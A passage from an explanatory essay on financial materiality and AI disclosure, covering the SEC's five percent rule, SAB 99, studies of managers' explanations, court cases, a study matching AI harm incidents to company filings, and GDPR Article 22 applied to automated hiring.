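| affects compliance with regulations | The company may be breaking a rule that it appears to meet |
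| affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | A lender may be entitled to demand its money back |
| increases managers' pay | Managers may have collected a bonus they didn't earn |
| conceals an unlawful transaction | A small bribe can have large legal consequences |

The staff said the list wasn't exhaustive. For example, they said managers who expect an error to move the share price significantly should take that into account, but can't rely on the expected reaction alone.

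A material error also remains material when another error offsets it. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but the accounts still mislead anyone who wants to know how much it sells. Several errors that are each immaterial can also be material together.

All nine considerations are reasons to treat a small error as material. The staff didn't list any reasons to treat a large error as immaterial, which became important when researchers later studied how managers were using their judgment.

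### A two percent error that changes the result

In another year, the same company again reports pre-tax income of $100 million and net income of $75 million. It has 50 million shares, so it earns $1.50 a share, exactly what analysts had forecast.

Now suppose the company left out $2 million of expenses. Its true pre-tax income was $98 million, and its true net income was $73.5 million, or $1.47 a share. The error is 2% of income, well below five percent, but without it the company would have missed its forecast by three cents. Someone who bought the shares because the company reported meeting its forecast would want to know that it had missed.

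The same $2 million error could also meet other criteria on the list. If the company earned $1.48 a share the year before, the error made a decline look like growth. If its managers received a bonus for reaching $1.50, the error increased their pay.

If analysts had forecast only $1.40, the error would not have hidden a failure to meet expectations, and without the trend or the bonus it would probably be immaterial. Two companies could therefore have identical accounts with identical mistakes, and only one would have to correct its accounts, because outside analysts had forecast different earnings for each. That seems right if the purpose is to tell investors what they would find important, but it makes one company's decision a poor guide to another's.

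### Small errors that add up

SAB 99 warned that small errors could accumulate over several years, but companies still disagreed about how to count them. According to CFO, a trade publication, accountants had used one of two methods for about 70 years. The "rollover" method counts only the error that arose in the current year. The "iron curtain" method counts the whole error on the balance sheet at year-end, whenever it arose.

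Suppose a company's threshold is $5 million, and each year for six years it fails to record another $1 million that it owes. Under the rollover method, the error is $1 million each year, so it never exceeds the threshold. Under the iron curtain method, the error accumulates and exceeds the threshold in the sixth year, when it reaches $6 million.

By then the error is also awkward to correct. Recording the whole $6 million as an expense in year six fixes the balance sheet but makes that year's profit $5 million too low, because only $1 million of the expense belongs to that year. Because of this problem, some companies had concluded that they should leave such errors on the balance sheet forever.

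The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) told companies to measure an error both by its effect on the current year's income and by its cumulative effect on the year-end balance sheet, and to correct the accounts if either figure was material. If correcting the whole error in the current year would distort that year's results, the company should correct the earlier years' figures when it next publishes them, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years. It doesn't have to amend the reports it has already filed.

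The iron curtain method isn't enough by itself either. If the company records the whole $6 million in year six, the year-end balance sheet is correct, so the method shows no error, even though that year's profit is $5 million too low.

A hiring tool could have a similar cumulative effect. If someone applies to fifty employers that use the same tool, and the tool slightly lowers their chances at each one, the total effect on them may be large even though no single employer would call the effect of its own decision material. An accountant can add up a company's errors because they all appear on one balance sheet, but no employer has records of what the other forty-nine did.

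### What managers told the SEC

Acito and colleagues studied managers' judgment through companies' correspondence with the SEC. When a company says it has corrected an immaterial error, the SEC's staff sometimes ask it to explain why the error was immaterial, and they later publish the exchange. Companies disclosed 2,748 such corrections between 2009 and 2015. The staff asked for an explanation in 116 cases, and the researchers read the 108 that the SEC hadn't kept confidential.

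In 76 of these cases, managers compared the error with some measure of earnings and called it immaterial. The median of the largest errors they reported was 23.7% of that period's earnings, and three-quarters were above 7.9%. Sara Lee, for example, wrote the SEC 13 pages about errors that exceeded five percent of net income in several periods. It concluded that they wouldn't have influenced a reasonable person, and the SEC staff didn't reply.

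These figures exaggerate how lax managers are. The staff mostly ask about doubtful cases, and the 23.7% is for the worst period in each case, often one in which the company earned very little. When the researchers compared each company's total error with its average annual earnings over three years, the mean was only 4.6% in the cases the staff asked about and 2.9% in the rest. Managers also seem to have been fairly open. Where the researchers could check, managers were no more likely to leave out the periods with the largest errors than other periods.

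Low earnings explain only about half of the quarters and years in which an error exceeded five percent. Auditors may be more forgiving of errors in past periods, which could explain some of the others. Across the whole database, the error exceeded five percent in 12.6% of the years in which a company made a one-off correction, compared with 25.9% of the earlier years that companies revised.

Some of the managers' excuses were also poor. They claimed 69 times that a quarter or year had been abnormally weak, so the percentage made the error look worse than it was. In 12 of those periods (17%), the figure was at least as high as the company's average over the previous three years, and the company wasn't close to breaking even. Comparing each period with the ones just before and after it instead raised the number of suspect claims to 18 (26%). The researchers found no case where the SEC's staff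 had questioned such a claim.

The staff seldom objected to anything else either. They challenged 17 of the 108 explanations and explicitly disagreed with seven, four of which they eventually accepted. They asked two of the companies to file a public warning that investors shouldn't rely on the old accounts. One did, but the other refused, and the staff took no further action.

In 41% of cases, managers admitted that at least one of the nine considerations in SAB 99 applied but still called the error immaterial. The most common admission was that the company could have measured the item precisely. SEC staff were more likely to challenge an explanation that contained such an admission, which gives managers a reason not to make one.

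So managers were using judgment mainly to excuse large errors, whereas SAB 99 had asked them to use it to catch small ones. Excusing a large error isn't necessarily wrong. The Supreme Court's test can be applied in both directions, and an SEC accountant had acknowledged in speeches in 2006 and 2007 that circumstances could excuse a large error. But a company that wants to avoid a restatement can find an argument that a large error is immaterial much more easily than its investors can find an argument that a small one is material.

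### How auditors set their own thresholds

Auditors set a dollar threshold for materiality when they plan an audit, and normally don't disclose it. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, obtained the actual thresholds from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors. They found that auditors considered revenue and assets as well as pre-tax income, rather than simply taking five percent of pre-tax income. The weight given to each measure depended on factors such as how well the client was doing.

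The researchers then worked out a normal range of thresholds for each client and looked at where its auditor's threshold fell in that range. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged less and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were more likely to restate their accounts later. This suggests that the room for judgment has a drawback, because a threshold within the normal range can still let through errors that matter.

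An auditor can only propose corrections, and managers often decline to make them, as Choudhary told the SEC's advisory committee. In a related study, the same three researchers found that companies that declined corrections had higher audit costs, more audit hours and a greater risk of restatement, according to the Eller College of Management's *Audit Research by Eller Accounting Professor Cited by Forbes* (2020). Leaving small errors uncorrected may cause some of these problems. Badly run companies may also be more likely both to decline corrections and to have trouble with their accounts.

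### Errors below five percent in court

Judges have mostly followed the SEC's staff. The leading case is *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Citizens, a utility and telephone company, had reported more than fifty consecutive years of growth. Investors claimed that it received $10.1 million in fees in 1995, didn't need them to meet its targets that year, and saved them to report as income in 1996.

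The trial judge noted that the fees at issue were 1.7% of annual revenue and dismissed the case, relying on a newspaper article which reported that most auditors looked for an effect of 3% to 10% on earnings. The appeals court reversed the dismissal. It said the judge should have compared the fees with income, because the investors claimed that the fees had no matching expenses, and should have looked at quarters as well as the full year, because Citizens published quarterly results. The $6.9 million in fees that Citizens reported in the first quarter of 1996 was 17.7% of that quarter's net income.

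The appeals judges also considered the investors' allegation that the fees concealed that Citizens would otherwise have had little or no growth to report that quarter. The judges said SAB 99 didn't have the force of law, but they found it persuasive.

In *Ganino* the error was well above five percent once the court measured it against a suitable base. The same court, the Second Circuit, went further in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), better known as *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, an investment firm, sold shares to the public in June 2007. Investors said it should have warned them about trouble at two companies it had invested in, FGIC and Freescale. FGIC had insured securities backed by risky mortgages, and Freescale, a chip-maker, had just lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer.

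Blackstone's stake in FGIC was 0.4% of the $88.4 billion it managed, and its investment in Freescale was about 3.5%. The trial judge found both immaterial, partly because gains elsewhere might offset the losses. The appeals court disagreed, because both investments belonged to Blackstone's private equity division, which the firm had promoted as the source of its reputation, and Freescale alone was 9.4% of that division's assets. The omissions also increased managers' pay and masked a likely change in earnings. And Blackstone couldn't use good news about one investment to offset bad news about another, just as a company can't use one accounting error to cancel another.

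Blackstone warned that it would have to publish a prospectus for every company it owned. The judges took the worry seriously, but answered that a company must disclose only material information that a rule requires it to disclose. Blackstone appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the judges had looked only at the division and ignored the business as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin* (2011).

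Both appeals came before any trial, and the court decided only that the investors' claims could go ahead, not whether Citizens or Blackstone had broken the law.

Defendants still win some of these cases early. Later in 2011 the same court ruled for the defendants in a dispute over troubled loans worth less than five percent of a company's assets, as the Harvard Law Review's *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank Securities Inc.* (2012) discusses. In 2015 it considered the SAB 99 factors and upheld the dismissal of a suit against the Royal Bank of Scotland, according to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds* (2015). The court therefore still gives the five percent threshold some weight, and an investor who complains about a smaller amount needs to show something more, such as that it involved an important division or hid a trend.

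### A number or a judgment

IR Impact's *Material things* (1999) reported that companies had asked the SEC for a clear guideline for years. Their request is easy to understand. A junior accountant can work out five percent of income in a minute, so under a five percent rule a manager would know whether an item was material before a court ruled on it. Under SAB 99, a manager can make an honest judgment about what investors care about and find out years later that a jury disagrees. Another advantage of a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check it. Britain and the Netherlands require auditors to publish their thresholds, but US and international standard-setters have declined to require this. That disagreement is the background to an experiment by Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020).

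The main objection is still Levitt's, that managers who know the limit can aim just below it. Employers could do the same if the law required disclosure only when an AI score made up at least five percent of an applicant's total mark. Some would surely set the score's weight at 4.9%, and it could still decide every close case.

I also think the rule is less predictable than its supporters suggest. Someone must first choose the base and the period, and decide how to treat a year in which the company barely made a profit. A regulator could settle all of this in advance, but then a company near break-even would have to restate its accounts over trivial mistakes. If the regulator instead let companies use "normal" earnings, managers would again have to rely on judgment.

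Defenders of judgment have more difficulty explaining the letters to the SEC. They can fairly say that many of the large percentages came from unusually weak periods, and that most of the managers' claims about those periods held up. But between a sixth and a quarter of the claims didn't, and the SEC's staff let all of them pass.

Frustratingly, the researchers found the suspect claims by simple division, using earnings the companies had already published. The staff could have done the same without a bright-line rule. They could treat five percent as a presumption in both directions, so that a company has to justify calling a larger error immaterial as carefully as SAB 99 makes it examine a smaller one. The staff could then check the figures in the company's answer. This would make it harder for managers to describe an ordinary year as a bad one, while still leaving them room for judgment.

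## What the investor test catches when AI does harm

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI, so companies decide what to tell investors about AI by applying the reasonable investor test, as they do for a merger or an accounting error. Researchers have compared a decade of the resulting filings with records of AI causing harm. This is the most direct study so far of how the test works for AI.

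### How AI gets into a company's filings

Companies usually discuss AI in their filings under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Item 105 requires a company to describe its material risks in the "Risk Factors" section of its annual report. Companies update these risks in quarterly reports and announce certain important events within four business days on a separate form, the 8-K.

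The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Conference Board figures in *Whose Risks Count?*. Many of these disclosures give little detail. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, report that Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce discuss AI risks only in "superficial boilerplate terms", and that SEC staff have repeatedly asked companies for more detail.

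The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on investors' interests, considered a draft recommendation on AI disclosure in December 2025. The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies say about AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft would have companies define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report how they use it. PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025) shows that the words "if material" applied only to the effects of using AI, so a company would have had to report the use itself even if it was not material to investors. The committee adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December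 4, 2025* (2025).

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea before the vote. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he said the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements for "every 'new thing' that affects a business", because existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects. The committee can only advise, and its proposal had not become a rule by the end of October 2026, when EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reviewed the matter.

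In 2026 the SEC moved further towards requiring less disclosure. In January Atkins ordered a review of Regulation S-K, citing Justice Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivial information (National Law Review, *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K*, 2026). In February he and a senior colleague called risk sections too long and defensive, and suggested a standard list of baseline risks or protection from liability (Jones Day, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026). The shareholder group As You Sow objected that companies' reports would become harder to compare if each company decided for itself what was material (Governance Intelligence, *SEC's proposed Regulation S-K reform ignores growing material risks*).

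### 1,901 incidents and what companies had warned of

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Simeon Allmendinger and three colleagues used three public databases to collect 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system had caused or contributed to harm. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used a system involved in at least one incident.

The researchers sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. For each incident, they checked whether a company involved had warned of that type of risk before the incident began, and whether it warned of it in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of that type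 of risk and did so again afterwards. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

The study excluded 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, excluded as a private company, had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The study also excluded 329 incidents that lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident, leaving 1,901.

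In 950 of these incidents, half the total, no company involved disclosed the type of risk before or after the incident. In 845, a company disclosed it both before and after. Companies disclosed it for the first time afterwards in only 99 incidents, and a company dropped an earlier warning in seven.

Overall, 67% of system failures were disclosed, compared with 2% of social system harms. The table shows how this gap changed over time.

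| Kind of harm | What it includes | Share disclosed in earlier years | Share disclosed since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | AI that breaks, makes errors or comes under attack | 39% (2016–19) | 81% |
| Representational harms | Discrimination or toxic content that demeans a group | 15% (2016–23) | 97% |
| Social system harms | Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 1% (2016–23) | 4% |

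A company that discloses many types of risk will cover many incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to estimate how often this would happen. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the social system harms, but they actually warned of 1%. Differences in openness between companies don't explain the gap either, since Alphabet had warned in advance of 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms.

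The row with the 97% figure excludes economic harms, such as losing a chance at a job, so the figure is less reassuring for job applicants than it looks. For discrimination as a whole, companies disclosed the risk in fewer than half of the incidents.

Companies also seem to have learned little from their own accidents, and their disclosures apparently followed the general discussion of AI instead. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Of the 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024.

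Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Earlier research found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC's staff published guidance in 2011, the link weakened because companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Similar guidance on AI could have the same effect.

### How far to trust the matching

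The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, do most of the sorting because 18,229 filings were too many to read easily by hand. The model followed written instructions and had to supply a quotation for every label. A person independently labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement between the person and the model was very good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A second model from the same family also relabelled a sample. The two models agreed less well about which organisation had used the AI system, at 0.66 to 0.84, and because they are related, they may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

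A bigger problem is that a filing can share a risk type with an incident but match it only loosely. The researchers had two models check 94 incidents that companies had supposedly covered, and each model judged that the filing described the right kind of harm in 89 of them. But by the main model's count, 43 of these matches rested on a general sentence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations, for instance, the matching warning was "AI algorithms may be flawed." Tesla's filings were much more specific and described crashes involving its driver-assistance software. The estimate that companies covered half of the incidents is therefore generous.

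The 2% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies had disclosed rose to about 42%. The researchers reasonably object that a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about damage to public information. Companies disclosed social system harms less often than system failures at every level of detail, but the size of that gap is much less certain.

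The researchers looked only at passages that mentioned AI or an AI technique, a limit that matters for employers. If an employer warned investors about discrimination lawsuits without mentioning AI, the warning wouldn't count, even though it would cover a lawsuit over a hiring tool. This may help explain why companies had warned in advance of 58% of the incidents in which they provided the AI system but only 24% of those in which they used someone else's.

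Finally, a missing warning doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of the 150 incidents in which its AI systems caused harm, but it is so large that few single incidents would matter to its shareholders. The same incident could be material at a small company because, as with the five percent rule, the result depends on what the harm is compared with.

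### Whether harm to others comes back to the company

US filings follow financial materiality. *Impact materiality* instead covers a company's serious effects on people, society or the environment, even if they never cost the company anything. A rule that applies both standards uses *double materiality*.

Defenders of the financial standard have a good reply to the complaint that it ignores victims. A serious harm should eventually cost the company money, because victims can sue, regulators can fine the company, and customers can leave. Investors will then hear about the harm.

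*Whose Risks Count?* gives this reply some support. Companies disclosed the risks of discrimination and privacy loss, which victims can complain or sue over, far more often than social system harms, which rarely give any one person a claim. Fraud also fits the pattern. In many of the fraud incidents, criminals used AI to run scams on a company's platform. The victims lost the money, US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, and companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 42% of cases.

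Of the 1,049 incidents in the study whose type of risk companies had not disclosed beforehand, only 9% led to disclosure afterwards. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers looked only as far as the next regular filing, which might be due within three months, while a lawsuit can take years. The long-run trend is better evidence of whether costs arrive "sooner or later". After ten years in which social system harms could have become expensive enough to mention, companies still left out 96% of those that occurred from 2024 onwards.

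The researchers couldn't observe what each incident cost. If social system harms cost companies little, the filings were right to omit them, but the reply is wrong about those harms. If they cost a material amount, the reply is right and the filings were deficient. Either way, someone relying on the filings would not have learned about them.

Governments could make the reply true by fining companies for more kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited AI practices. The researchers favour this approach alongside impact materiality. But a regulator has to discover a harm before fining anyone for it, so investor disclosure would mostly repeat what the regulator already knew.

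The EU has tried double materiality. Its sustainability reporting rules require large companies to report on a topic if it is important to their finances or if their effects on people or the environment are serious enough. The standards cover ten topics, including climate change, workers and consumers. None is specifically about AI, and a rejected job applicant is arguably neither a worker nor a consumer.

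Early experience suggests that changing the definition only partly solves the problem. In the first two years of reports, companies were less likely to treat harm to surrounding communities as material than harm to workers or consumers, according to research that Allmendinger and his colleagues cite. US filings show the same bias towards identifiable victims, which the European rule was designed to avoid. The researchers suggest comparing European reports with the incidents in their own data to see whether those reports include the missing social harms.

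There will be fewer reports to compare, because EU legislators agreed in December 2025 to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. An employer with 800 staff would be exempt, no matter how many applicants its software ranked.

### Applicants A and B as an investor sees them

Suppose the employer in the hiring example is a listed company that earns $75 million a year. Suppose also that its ranking tool unlawfully moves older applicants down the list, that A is one of them, and that each person with a claim would receive $10,000. The table excludes tax and legal fees.

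| Applicants with a claim | Total cost | Share of a year's net income | Share if the company has a 10% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A alone) | $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 300 (one hiring round) | $3 million | 4% | 0.4% |
| 4,000 (several years of hiring) | $40 million | 53% | 5.3% |

The tool treats A identically in every row. A reasonable investor would ignore the first row and would very likely want to know about the last. The middle row is below five percent, but under SAB 99 the company should still consider that the conduct was unlawful. Whether the ranking is material depends on how many other people can sue over it.

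B's case is less likely to come to an investor's attention. The 900 applicants whose files nobody opened share a complaint about the ranking, so they can more easily sue as a group. B's complaint is that a language model may have left the best answer out of one interview summary, and someone would have to examine each interviewed applicant's summary separately. Unless the model made the same mistake systematically, B's case would probably never reach the bottom row.

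Some harms to applicants would never become material. If the tool ranked people badly but didn't disadvantage any legally protected group, A would probably have no claim. An investor might care that the company was missing good candidates, but that is a different concern from A's, and the effect would be hard to detect in the company's results.

Even in the last row, the employer could probably satisfy Item 105 with a paragraph saying that its hiring software might produce biased results and expose the company to lawsuits. That could be useful to a shareholder, but A would learn only that the company used such software, and only if A thought to read the filing.

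### Exaggeration and silence

A company is more likely to get into trouble with the SEC for exaggerating its use of AI than for saying nothing about it. FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI* reports Atkins as saying that the agency has already acted against people who made false or inflated claims about AI in their products. In January 2025, for instance, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice software for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to intervene in most orders.

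Investors have also sued over false or misleading statements about AI. Strauss and colleagues count 7 such class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to about October. They call this rise "near exponential", but three counts are too few to show that, and the last is lower than the one before.

The imbalance arises because the rule against half-truths covers claims like Presto's but not silence, and applicants mostly face silence. An employer has good reason to tell shareholders how many hours its ranking tool saves, but much less reason to tell A that the tool is why nobody opened the file.

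Companies can also mislead by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this in its warnings about the misuse of user data. An appeals court later allowed similar claims by investors to proceed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question. Companies' warnings about AI often take this form. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned investors about attacks on its AI systems, and in its next filing it changed the wording but added nothing about that risk. Of the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, companies themselves reported only 33.

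The SEC may soon look harder at AI companies' disclosures. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining them, as Prentice reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (2026). He spoke amid investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals between AI companies, so the agency is unlikely to focus on the people AI systems harm. Its enforcement actions also fell, to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

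### Two proposals to extend disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI as it has treated cybersecurity. In 2023 the SEC began requiring companies to report material cyber incidents within four business days and to describe each year how they manage cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues propose the same two duties for AI, supported by guidance on which AI incidents are material and by continued enforcement.

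Strauss and colleagues based their case partly on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Of the filings with enough text to assess, a language model rated two-thirds positive in tone and 18% negative. This is only modest evidence that companies hide bad news, because they use the form largely to announce contracts and financial results. Strauss and colleagues also say the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but the source they cite is the SEC's rule itself, which predates any filings made under it.

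Strauss and colleagues also proposed tightening the SEC's registration rules so that large private AI companies had to file. Since 2012 US law has let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders of record, instead of 500, before it must register, provided that fewer than 500 of them are ordinary investors without high incomes or wealth. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count. Tightening these rules may be their most consequential proposal. Many incidents in the Allmendinger study involved private companies, so the change might bring more AI harm under the filing rules than a new form would. They also argued that if the SEC ended quarterly reporting, it should demand faster reports of important events. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies report twice a year, according to the CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026).

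Strauss and colleagues would still have companies disclose to investors, and would require a report when an AI failure had a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. They suggest that companies watch for statistically significant changes in figures such as the share of loan applications they refuse, and have lawyers decide whether a change is material. An employer could monitor its ranking tool in the same way, but would miss the problem if the tool had ranked older applicants lower from its first day, because the figures would not change.

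In July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, published a broader proposal in draft, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*. It covers AI's effects on people and society as well as risks to the company, and names hiring among the effects on workers that companies should consider. To decide which effects come first, it suggests asking how many people an effect reaches, how serious it is, and whether anyone can put it right. Harm from the ranking tool would be hard to put right once the employer had filled all ten posts.

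But the draft is voluntary, and each company keeps the definition of materiality that already applies to it. The draft even tells companies to disregard a reporting standard's requirement if the resulting information isn't material. An employer reporting under the European rules might therefore describe how its tool affects applicants, while one that files only with the SEC could follow the same recommendations and mention the tool only as a legal risk.

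## The European Union's tests, from "solely" automated to "materially influencing"

European Union law gives rights to the people a decision affects, such as rejected applicants, who learn little from securities filings written for shareholders. It has two main thresholds for when those rights apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act, passed in 2024, covers a list of sensitive AI uses but exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. It also has rules on labelling AI-made content, which apply whether or not the content influences a decision.

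### What "solely" triggers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right works as a ban, which applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the result.

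The GDPR's information duties for automated decisions also depend on the word "solely". An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so when it collects their data, and again if they ask later. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain how the decisions are likely to affect them.

Using one threshold for both a ban and a disclosure duty is awkward because a court that reads "solely" broadly gives more people an explanation but also outlaws more decisions. An unnecessary notice does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, so legislators who only wanted to inform people could have set the threshold lower.

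Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the word "solely" had concerned lawyers for years. Read literally, it would let an employer avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. California's regulators later wrote a similar test for human involvement.

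The guidelines aren't binding, though the Court of Justice has cited them. The test in them is how much influence the human has, but the software can have a lot of influence even when the human does too. Suppose a recruiter reads every file, knows how to interpret the score, and overrules it for one applicant in twenty. The recruiter has real influence, so none of the decisions is solely automated. The score may still have determined the outcome for most of the other nineteen, and those applicants have no right to an explanation of it under Article 22.

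### A credit score as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA, one company did the automated scoring and another refused the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down the applicant, known as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

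OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection regulator of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The regulator sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court. The German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023.

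Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. If the relevant decision was the lender's refusal, SCHUFA had a good argument, because it hadn't refused anybody and the lender's staff might have played some part.

The judges instead treated the score itself as the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Software calculated the score, so it easily met the "solely" requirement. The lender's behaviour mattered only for the remaining condition, the effect on the applicant. According to the German court, the bank refuses a consumer whose score is too low "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22.

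The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the court reasoned, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The lender might owe OQ an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This result seems sensible, but oddly, whether the agency's score counts as a decision depends on what the client does with it. The same score could be a prohibited decision if SCHUFA sends it to a bank that always follows it, but ordinary information if the bank investigates further. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

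The ruling also depends heavily on the German court's finding about what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement didn't help, because the humans followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. Neither the judges nor the GDPR sets a percentage. A refusal rate of 98% after a low score presumably meets the standard and 50% presumably doesn't, but the wide range in between is open to argument.

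### Almost all of which cases?

The choice of denominator causes problems here, as it did for accountants deciding what to take five percent of. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications.

| SCHUFA score | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Sufficient | 800 | 240 | 30% |

The bank refused 436 people, 240 of whom had a sufficient score, so it could say that most of its refusals had nothing to do with a low score. The Court of Justice looked only at people in the first row, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect someone who has just received a low score. An applicant in the second row would find it much harder to show that the score was decisive.

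Even 98% doesn't measure the AI's influence, because the bank would have refused some of those 196 people without any score, after discovering their missed payments itself. The judges didn't try to establish how many such people there were.

This matters more in hiring, because employers reject nearly everyone. In the running example, the employer rejected all 900 applicants ranked below 100th, but also 90 of the top 100. If the recruiter had ignored the ranking and picked ten people at random, the employer would still have rejected about 99% of the low-ranked applicants. In that case, a court that applied "in almost all cases" mechanically would find the ranking decisive even though it had no effect.

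A better figure for hiring is the share of files the recruiter opened, which was 100% above the cut-off and zero below it.

### A and B under Article 22

A has a strong case. The recruiter was free to open any file but considered only A's rank. Stopping after 100 files was a human choice about workload rather than an assessment of A, and it falls well short of the review that the regulators' guidelines describe. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers.

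The guidelines count denying someone an employment opportunity as a significant effect. That weighs against another argument the employer might make, that the effect on A wasn't significant, since the average applicant had only a 1% chance of getting a job. The argument would also remove the protection from almost everyone who applies for a popular job.

A may not need the SCHUFA ruling. If the employer runs the tool itself, or a supplier runs it on the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection. The ruling would matter if an outside firm scored candidates on its own account and sold the scores to many employers, because A could then ask that firm for an explanation too.

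If Article 22 does apply, disclosure is not enough, because the employer also needs one of the exceptions. The guidelines accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting before it can enter into a contract with anyone. That need is harder to argue with 1,000 applications, which a recruiter could read in about 83 hours at five minutes each.

B is in a weaker position. The ranking got B an interview, but the recruiter met B before deciding. Even if the recruiter relied a good deal on the language model's summary, it would be hard to call that decision solely automated.

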